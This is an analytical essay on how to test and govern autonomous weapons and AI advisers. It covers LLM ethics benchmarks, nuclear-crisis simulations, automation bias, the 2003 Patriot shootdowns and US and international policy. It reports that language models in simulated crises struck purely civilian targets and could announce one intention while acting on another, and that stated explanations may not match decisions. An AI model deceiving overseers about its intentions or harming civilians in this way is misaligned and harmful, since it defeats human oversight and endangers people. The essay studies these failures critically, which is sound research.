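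They then ran the model five times with the high description and five times with the low one. Answers given under the target description counted for a choice, and those given under the opposite description counted against it. This raised the figures to 83% and 86%. Another model, Falcon 7B, scored just below 50% on both with the same procedure. On the high targets it scored 47%, compared with 61% when it had no instructions.

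The people who wrote the scenarios also assigned the labels, which they deliberately made obvious. The experiment showed that a person can steer some models towards a trait, but it did not compare the models with any particular trusted medic.

Steering can also succeed and still produce a bad decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), which used the same triage data, a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. An uninstructed model treated the thief first, but a model told to reward moral merit treated the other patient first, which matched its target. In war, the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who medics treat first.

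Somebody at the base would have to choose which commander the armed drone should copy. A drone matched to a cautious commander and another matched to a bold one could both get full marks and make opposite decisions about the roof.

### Consistency across equivalent cases

Testers who don't know the right answer to a question can still check whether a machine answers it consistently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, asking every question five times with the options in a random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers were the same for only 43% of the questions.

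This is a demanding measure, since a model that gave its most common answer on 85% of runs would give the same answer all five times on only about 44% of questions. At that rate, at least four of the five answers would match on about 84% of questions, but the actual figure was 67%. The models' answers must have been close to evenly split on some questions. A single run of the rooftop case could therefore be a poor guide to what the machine would do next time.

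Before testing consistency across cases, someone has to decide which cases are equivalent. Jensen and colleagues changed only the country that the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. That might be prejudice or a reasonable response to North Korea's position, and Jensen and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish the two.

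Some comparisons are easier to judge. Changing the colour of the block of flats should make no difference to the machine's choice. Raising the expected civilian deaths from three to eight should never make it more likely to attack. If it waits at three and attacks at eight, with everything else the same, all ten commanders could agree that something is wrong, even though they disagree about what to do at three.

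Judgement under time pressure needs to be tested separately. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero in games without a deadline to 75% in games with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100% to a third. Tests without a deadline may therefore be a poor guide to how a machine would decide during a raid. Consistency is also a limited measure, because a machine that always attacked would score perfectly.

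### Compliance with a limit set beforehand

If a commander forbids an armed drone to attack when it predicts more than two civilian deaths, testers can stage cases and count violations. This test measures compliance with the limit. The commander remains responsible for whether two was the right number.

DARPA's more ambitious ASIMOV programme aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult military tasks are and how ready autonomous weapons are to perform them. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the work, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said the agency did not know whether it was possible.

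*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark with much the same aim. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding but does not mention ASIMOV. Its contributors include staff of Kitware and Duality, two companies that a Duality AI press release (2025) links to ASIMOV.

One approach breaks five Pentagon principles for AI, such as "traceable" and "governable", into 135 things that a simulator can record. It also gives each simulated run an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100. In an example about spotting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest of these conditions sets the score. A run in thick fog with almost no rain therefore counts as easy, because success in it doesn't show how the system would perform in rain.

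These conditions mostly describe how hard it is to see. On a clear day at noon, the block of flats would rate near the bottom of that scale, but the officers would disagree about it just as much. Diller and colleagues did vary the density and closeness of civilians in their experiment, which is closer to the problem.

The experiment tested one simulated drone in 215 configurations as it searched for targets such as a mobile radar. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. This useful finding came from checking whether the drone kept to a limit that people had set in advance, which was not to mark targets near bystanders.

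A buyer who saw only the scores could prefer a machine that failed a check to one that passed them all, because failing can raise the score. In a worked example, a machine that passes three checks, with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, scores 30, the lowest of the three, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest check, its score rises to 50 and the confidence falls to about 66%.

Experts can also write a limit as a checklist. For *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), military lawyers used past cases to turn proportionality into a list of items that compare expected military advantage with expected harm. Nine language models then recommended actions in 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. Their rates of legal compliance ranged from 31%, for a small model that fits on a laptop, to 92%. Three of the nine models also judged the recommendations against the checklist, so the high scores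 are somewhat suspect. Other lawyers might have written a different checklist, and using only one hides that disagreement.

Li and colleagues also compressed the small models, as engineers might do to fit them into a weapon, and one model's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. A force should therefore test the exact version of a model it intends to use.

Some limits are so basic that officers should not disagree about them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models directed six imaginary states for 14 turns. Gemini-2.5 ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target in about 17% of its runs, and LLaMA-3.1 did so in 67%. Both models are now old, so the method matters more than the rates.

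Drinkall also gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, a change that a test of single questions would have missed. But Drinkall set the expected civilian deaths for military targets at zero, so an attack on the man on the roof would have added nothing to the total, even with a family asleep below him.

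### The quality of stated reasons

A machine might hold fire because it detected a family in the flats, or because it misidentified the launcher as an aerial. Testers who recorded only its choice would score both cases the same. They can expose the mistake by asking for reasons, which language models readily generate.

Knowing a rule is easier than judging how it applies. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. The models tested averaged between 81% and 95%. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The model does not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.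 Johns and colleagues removed questions when reviewers disagreed about the answer, which makes sense in a test of knowledge but excludes the cases where judgement matters most.

In the *WARBENCH* experiment, models that named the relevant legal limits more often also complied with them more often. This suggests that many violations began when a model failed to identify a limit that applied. But larger models did better at both, so the link may partly reflect general ability.

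A good explanation may also have little to do with the decision. When Hu and colleagues combined ten answers into one choice, their software displayed a random explanation from those supporting that choice. In Payne's crises, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, and the game let them announce one intention and act on another. At the base, testers could check a stated reason by changing the relevant fact and running the case again. If the machine's stated reason for holding fire is the family, they can remove the family. If it still holds fire, the family was at most part of the reason.

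### Judging in advance or at the time of attack

None of these measures settles when somebody has to make the judgement. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describe two readings of the law. On the first, the law regulates only effects, so a force may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. They say states have yet to answer several questions, including how far ahead of an attack people may make these evaluations.

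Those who favour advance judgement can point to weapons already in use. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that a guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because people made that decision when they launched it. They find this harder to say of a mine that waits for a particular engine noise, and harder still of an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat.

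The base commander could set a limit stricter than the law for attacks on the roof. Before dusk, the commander orders that the armed drone may attack a rooftop launcher only if a person has confirmed within the last 30 minutes that the building is empty, and that it must turn away if anyone on the roof raises their hands. The commander can do this because the law forbids excessive harm but does not oblige anyone to attack. The stricter limit avoids the hardest comparison, since nobody has to weigh civilian lives if the building is empty. The drawback is that the man may go on launching drones from above an occupied flat, even where some officers would have judged an attack lawful.

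At nine o'clock, a family runs into the building to shelter from the raid. The last confirmation is 20 minutes old, within the 30-minute limit, so the order still permits the attack, although the judgement behind it is now wrong. The commander could shorten the limit to one minute, but then a person would be judging almost at the time of attack anyway.

A looser limit could also permit an attack that has lost much of its value. Suppose the order had allowed up to two expected civilian deaths because stopping 20 drones seemed to justify them. If the man has launched his last drone and is packing up, the attack now gains far less, but it would still be allowed because the limit depends only on expected civilian deaths, which haven't changed.

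Surrender is the best argument for making a judgement at the time of the attack, because nobody can decide in advance whether a person will be surrendering. The commander can only decide beforehand what the machine should do when in doubt. A rule such as "turn away from raised hands" does not protect a wounded person who cannot lift their arms, and a crew could easily exploit it by raising their hands between launches.

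But a person who judges at the time may be worse placed than one who judged in advance. The supervisor may have ten seconds and a camera that cannot show what is under the roof, whereas the commander had an afternoon and could telephone the police. Van Diggelen and colleagues recognise this trade-off and recommend making as many of the moral decisions as possible in advance, then letting people adjust them at the last moment.

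*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests another way to deal with changing circumstances. According to the paper, an autonomous weapon could simulate many situations with different levels of proportionality and protection for its own side, work out how much weight to give each, and then decide whether to fire. The weights could change with the situation, but no person would have chosen them before or during the attack.

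For an attack on the roof, the commander can set the warhead size, the permitted area and the greatest acceptable harm before dusk. Who is inside, whether the man has surrendered and what an attack would still achieve can all change within minutes, so a person with a live picture and time to look at it needs to judge them. If the radio link fails, the drone should not attack. The gun is simpler because it fires over an empty heath at drones with nobody on board, and an officer's judgement from the afternoon will usually still hold that night.

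## Testing the supervisor together with the machine

The base's order for the quiet month requires a human to approve every shot. This approval is useful only if the supervisor can find out that a label is wrong and has time to act on it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, start from the premise that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not acceptable human control. Testers therefore have to put the supervisor in front of the screen during a realistic raid and count the errors that neither she nor the computer catches.

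### Forty-eight labels in ten minutes

On the raid night, the computer labels an average of 48 objects hostile. Suppose all of them appear within ten minutes. Until now the supervisor has had ten seconds for each object, which is enough to glance at the picture and react. A proper check takes 30 seconds, because she also replays the track, looks at the list of friendly flights and calls a neighbouring unit if something doesn't fit. She can make 20 such checks in ten minutes, which leaves 28 objects without one.

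The staff have to decide what happens to those 28. The supervisor could approve them unchecked, the gun could engage them automatically, or it could hold fire and let them through. In the first two cases, the gun fires at nearly 28 hostile drones, and on about two nights in seven it also fires at something harmless. But if the supervisor approves them unchecked, she will be on record as having authorised 28 shots that nobody examined, and an enquiry may blame her for a workload that the staff created. If the gun is going to fire anyway, the staff should say so in the order. Holding fire protects the harmless objects but lets nearly 28 armed drones reach the base.

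More supervisors would help, but the base would need at least three people because 48 checks take 24 minutes of work. It would need more when drones arrive in bunches. The doubtful objects that the computer refers to the supervisor would add about three minutes of work if they came in the same period.

She can also use her 20 checks better. If she checks objects in order of arrival, she will mostly confirm obvious quadcopters. The staff could require her approval before the gun fires at anything large or fast enough to have a crew, and let it engage the rest unless she vetoes. Radar can measure size and speed without the classifier, so this rule would still protect a helicopter that the computer had labelled a drone.

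The staff's draft limits allow ten seconds for a veto, which is too short for a 30-second check. A drone that the computer labels ten seconds after detection has 50 seconds left to fly, so a 30-second veto would leave the gun 20 seconds to hit it. That is enough time for one drone, but probably not for five.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Both batteries had people at the controls.

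Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

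The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight groups of contributing factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a descending jet met those criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated from headquarters, not that it fired automatically.

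Patriot crews had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible, and together they are worrying because a crew that followed its rules had very little reason to refuse the shot.

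After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who led a study of the shootdowns, describes how they tried to get one. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each engagement, while in automatic mode the crew can only veto it. The commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

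On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official summary. One battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. Each report made people at the other sites more confident that the track was a missile, and the centre ordered two missiles to be launched, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

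Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had created the track of a missile that did not exist. The officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The Army's inquiry reports are secret, so the public record is not enough to determine which account is right.

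The two versions call for different tests. In the official summary, people treated agreement between two batteries as independent confirmation. If each battery has a one-in-100 chance of a false track and the errors are independent, both will be wrong together one time in 10,000. If the same interference causes both errors, both can be wrong together as often as one time in 100. In Hawley's version, the officer did not know, or forgot, what the order would make the machine do. Army units already guard against such misunderstandings between people by having subordinates explain an order back to their commander, as Madison and colleagues describe. The base's testers could likewise ask the supervisor to explain what the gun will do if she says nothing, if her screen fails, or if she takes it off standby.

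Patriot was also useful in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But two of the 11 engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, compared with those nine missiles, and thought that a largely automatic protocol designed for heavy missile attacks was a poor match for those conditions.

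Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but the crews who trusted it were not taught this in training. The Army admitted in a 2003 briefing that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

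After the second shootdown, the Air Force first withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for such approval, and that luckily no more came. The Army later added oversight to the decision chain, included similar incidents in its training and taught crews to query the computer's classifications. By 2017, however, Hawley still found the training too short, and crews still made the same kind of error in tests when events didn't follow the script. The British recommendations included a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

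In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that they had mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts from the Navy's investigation. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account of that investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. When the systems a supervisor uses for checking fail that often, the supervisor will learn to work without them.

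### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The shootdowns suggest it matters, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody counted how often crews correctly overruled their computers.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answers. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

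Participants who knew the least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The pattern is plausible, but switching is an imprecise measure of bias because it includes following good advice as well as bad. Participants got only 2.65 of their five practice answers right on average, barely better than guessing between two options, and somebody who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer.

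Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to the question of the supervisor. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which anybody could check the advice against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of their answers, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

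This result is encouraging for military training, but it does not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one country, were tested three years later, and did not have to fight a raid. Even so, 8.3% is high for a task in which the evidence was on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets switched almost twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. They interpreted this as well-judged trust. But they had made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often, so the label the cadets responded to had no bearing on accuracy. A supervisor who hears that the gun "passed its tests" could make the same mistake in fog if the tests didn't cover those conditions.

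Their finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials also needs caution. For the cadets, that means 229 of 516 trials. Only about half of the 516 can have had correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count probably includes trials in which participants' first answer already matched the advice and they kept it.

### Planting errors

At the base, testers can plant errors to measure how well the supervisor catches the machine's mistakes. They run a simulated raid on her real screen, label some harmless objects hostile, and count how many of those labels she vetoes. They must also count the correct labels she vetoes, since a supervisor who vetoed everything would catch every planted error. Testers should label some hostile drones "bird" to find out whether she notices threats the computer has dismissed. Kahn and colleagues could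 not test for that kind of failure because their participants always received advice before they could change an answer.

The supervisor would have to catch 29 wrong labels in a row to show with 95% confidence that she catches more than 90% of them. The computer makes one such error every two raid nights, so 29 in a single exercise would put her on her guard. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A test full of errors will therefore overstate how well she catches them. If the base has six supervisors and plants one error in each one's weekly exercise, it will have 29 results in about five weeks without making anybody unusually suspicious.

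When planted errors appear matters as much as how many there are. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air-defence training asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert for that long in those conditions. Some planted errors should therefore come in the last hour of a dull shift. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises, and the same scenarios would serve as tests.

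The testers should then vary the number of labels a minute, the information on the screen and the supervisor's experience, one at a time. Suppose she catches 80% of wrong labels when she has 30 seconds for each and 30% when she has ten. In the ten-minute raid, 20 thirty-second checks would stop an average of 0.17 wrong shots, and ten-second checks of all 48 objects would stop almost as many, 0.15. If her catch rate stays the same when the testers hide the list of friendly flights, she is probably not using the list.

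### Machine alone, person alone and both together

Comparing error rates doesn't show whether a supervisor is useful, because her value depends on whether she makes her mistakes about the same objects as the computer. Some officers will object that people make more mistakes than machines, so a supervisor only adds errors, and some cases support them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected that output before the ship shot the aircraft down.

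The testers give the same objects to the computer alone, to the supervisor alone and to both together. Suppose the supervisor, working alone with 30 seconds per object, has a false alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 10%, compared with the computer's 1% and 5%. When she checks the computer's hostile labels, she rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. She can check everything in the quiet month, but only 20 objects in the ten-minute raid, where she takes them as they come.

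| Arrangement | Quiet month: harmless objects fired at | Quiet month: hostile drones not fired at | Raid: harmless objects fired at | Raid: hostile drones not fired at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Supervisor alone | 29.7 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 41.0 |
| Both, with her approval required | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 31.2 |
| Both, with a veto only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 3.5 |

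The table leaves out the objects that the computer refers to the supervisor, and her review of them would recover some of the drones it misses. In the quiet month she is worse than the computer on both counts, yet together they fire at a fifth as many harmless objects as the computer alone and miss only about half a drone more. This is because she usually recognises a gull that the classifier mistakes for a drone. If both judged from the same blurred picture, she would catch far fewer of its errors, and the officers' objection would be right.

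On the raid night, requiring her approval would be disastrous, because 31 of the 50 drones would arrive without being fired at. Hawley, despite his doubts about Patriot, also warns that people who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Even the veto lets one more drone through almost every night, while saving one harmless object every six nights.

A simple condition shows when her checks are worth having. Let c be the share of wrong hostile labels that she stops, w the share of right ones that she stops, and r the number of right labels for each wrong one. If letting a drone through is as bad as firing at a harmless object, she improves the result only when

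c / w > r

The supervisor's ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. In the quiet month r is slightly below 1, so she helps a great deal. On the raid night r is 95, so she makes the result worse unless firing at something harmless is at least six times as bad as letting a drone through. Firing at an air ambulance is certainly that bad and firing at a gull is not, which is another reason to use her 20 checks on whatever might have people on board.

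If the classifier's false alarm rate on the raid night fell from 1% to 0.1%, r would rise to 950, and she would meet a wrong label only once in 20 such nights. By that condition, her few mistaken vetoes would then outweigh the errors she caught. She would also get less practice at catching errors. The staff could narrow her task to stopping fire when a friendly or crewed aircraft comes near, and give her a separate source of information about those aircraft. They would have to test her again in that role, because her catch rate for mislabelled gulls is a poor guide to how quickly she would recognise a helicopter.

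## What law and policy allow a state to delegate

The base's staff now have error rates for the computer, the supervisor and the two working together. Before the commander uses those figures to give the gun any authority, a lawyer has to establish how much the state allows. A law or policy could set an authority level, for example by requiring a person to approve every shot. It could set a competence threshold, such as a false alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. Or it could set only a procedure, such as the signatures a weapon needs before it enters service. The texts now in force mostly set procedures, and none of those discussed below contains an error rate.

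### Legal review

The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and carry out attacks, and it does not define levels of competence or authority for machines. It forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but it does not specify how often a weapon may hit the wrong thing before that ban applies. Whoever conducts the legal review must judge this for each weapon.

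The reviewer needs the testers' results and a description of where the base will use the gun. She is unlikely to object to a low error rate over an empty heath in clear air, where most false alarms are gulls. The same software might fail her review for use over a town, or in fog, where its false alarm rate is 5.5%. A useful review therefore approves the gun for stated conditions, which then limit any authority the commander grants. Article 36 does not tell states how to conduct a review or require them to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely check whether a review imposed any conditions.

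Under a memorandum from Hegseth, American reviews of counter-drone weapons should now generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewer has the necessary information, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That is enough time to read a test report but not to run new trials in fog. The reviewer's best protection is to insist, before the 10 days begin, that the necessary information include separate error rates for each part of the operating envelope.

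Under the memorandum, any official who refuses a request to use a counter-drone weapon must also record the reasons and send them to a joint task force. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. These rules put pressure on officials to approve requests, which is defensible when drones are killing people at bases but risky when test evidence is limited.

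### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 has been the main American policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define the phrase. A supervisor exercises judgement by approving each shot, and a commander also exercises it by deciding in the afternoon that the gun may fire over the heath that night. The staff could therefore defend level 3 for firing in the quiet month and level 4 on the raid night, and the phrase alone would not rule out level 5.

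Because the wording is vague, the department can treat a gun that stops mortar rounds differently from a weapon that attacks occupied buildings, but outsiders cannot tell when the department has broken its own rule. Bloomberg News reports that the wording falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want, although that phrase is just as vague.

The directive is more specific about testing and training, which must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or get more input from its operator, much as Gillespie's nodes do when no permitted plan remains. The operator's screen must also clearly show which actions she has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. In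 Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready had lost track of this distinction.

None of this sets a competence threshold. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it does not say what levels are acceptable. It lists "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" among the research priorities that a senior official must oversee, so in 2023 the department thought such thresholds still needed work.

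### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, with the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour, that the legal review is complete, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings and data.

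The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

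All but the semi-autonomous weapons qualify only when they attack materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.

The base's gun qualifies as a supervised defence of a staffed installation. It has a mode in which it fires without approval, so it does not count as semi-autonomous even in the quiet month, when a person approves every shot. The jammer would be exempt even if nobody supervised it.

But the gun's exemption has limits that a commander might overlook. A single drone that hovers 3 kilometres away for an hour is hardly a time-critical attack, so using the raid-night mode against it may fall outside the exemption. The armed drone that might attack the man launching from the rooftop would need senior approval if it selected him by itself, because he is not materiel. The directive forbids senior commanders to let their forces use a weapon outside its exemption without that approval.

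A weapon can also meet the directive's definition of "operator-supervised" when its supervisor cannot properly check every target. The definition requires that operators be able to intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". On the raid night, the supervisor has time to properly check only 20 of the 48 objects that the computer labels hostile. The gun's design meets the definition because it has a working stop button, but she would not know when to press it for the other 28 objects. Realistic tests could reveal this problem, but the directive sets no minimum share of wrong labels that she has to catch.

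The same exemption appears to fit Patriot, whose crews killed three allied airmen in 2003. A weapon can therefore have a record of fatal errors and still avoid senior review because it does a familiar job. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, operator training and legal review. The programme must document why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before service.

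### How firm the American limits are

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), allowed the same kind of waiver but expressly excluded the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exclusion, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. The 2023 version also added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

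Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision had turned a vague process into a usable one without imposing major new limits. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that, as of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review. A Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems at a briefing in January 2023. If no weapon has gone through review, the process may have deterred risky proposals, or programmes may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

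The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the policy, until 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. A buyer who designs a gun around one of its exemptions should expect that exemption to change.

Congress could make the limits firmer by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into statute, and it repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It makes the phrase more specific by requiring that a weapon allow for human supervision, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene,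 end an attack or return to manual control.

These requirements come closer to an authority level than anything in the directive because they would rule out a gun that nobody could stop, though they would still allow a gun to fire without approval. The draft also requires records of the data and logic behind target selection, which would help an enquiry trace a shot through the base's nodes. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so a base could learn that the same software had mistaken a helicopter for a drone elsewhere. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

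The committee's draft would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work as intended, although the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that a related provision, for a robotics command, appeared only in the Senate's version and that the final bill was still undecided.

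### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, so the base's approval and veto modes could both comply. A ministry directive, JSP 936 (2024), tells project teams how to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including by assessing risks and naming accountable people. Neither document specifies which decisions a person must make in real time or sets a general pass mark.

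NATO's 2021 AI strategy is even less specific. Its six principles include reliability, which means testing a system within well-defined uses, and governability, which includes being able to switch the system off. The principles are useful headings for a test plan, but a staff could not derive a grade for the gun from them.

In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2022, China kept to the narrow view it had taken in 2018. It called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, indiscriminate and impossible to stop, operate without human intervention throughout a task, and extend their own abilities through learning. China would accept autonomous weapons that stay under human control and can be halted by a person at any time. The base's gun easily meets both conditions. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes new binding rules, and its position adds no authority level or competence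 threshold.

### The experts' text in Geneva

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties negotiate a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in the United Nations record of a later meeting.

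The main dispute was over human control. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (December 2025), a working draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair asked whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. At the base, the answer would determine whether the limits the commander set that afternoon are enough or the supervisor must also watch during the raid.

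According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair moved the phrase in early 2026 from a part of the draft about existing law to one about duties specific to these weapons. The move could make the phrase look like a new obligation. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye later said that the text's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Governments that accept the wording may therefore still disagree about what a commander has to do.

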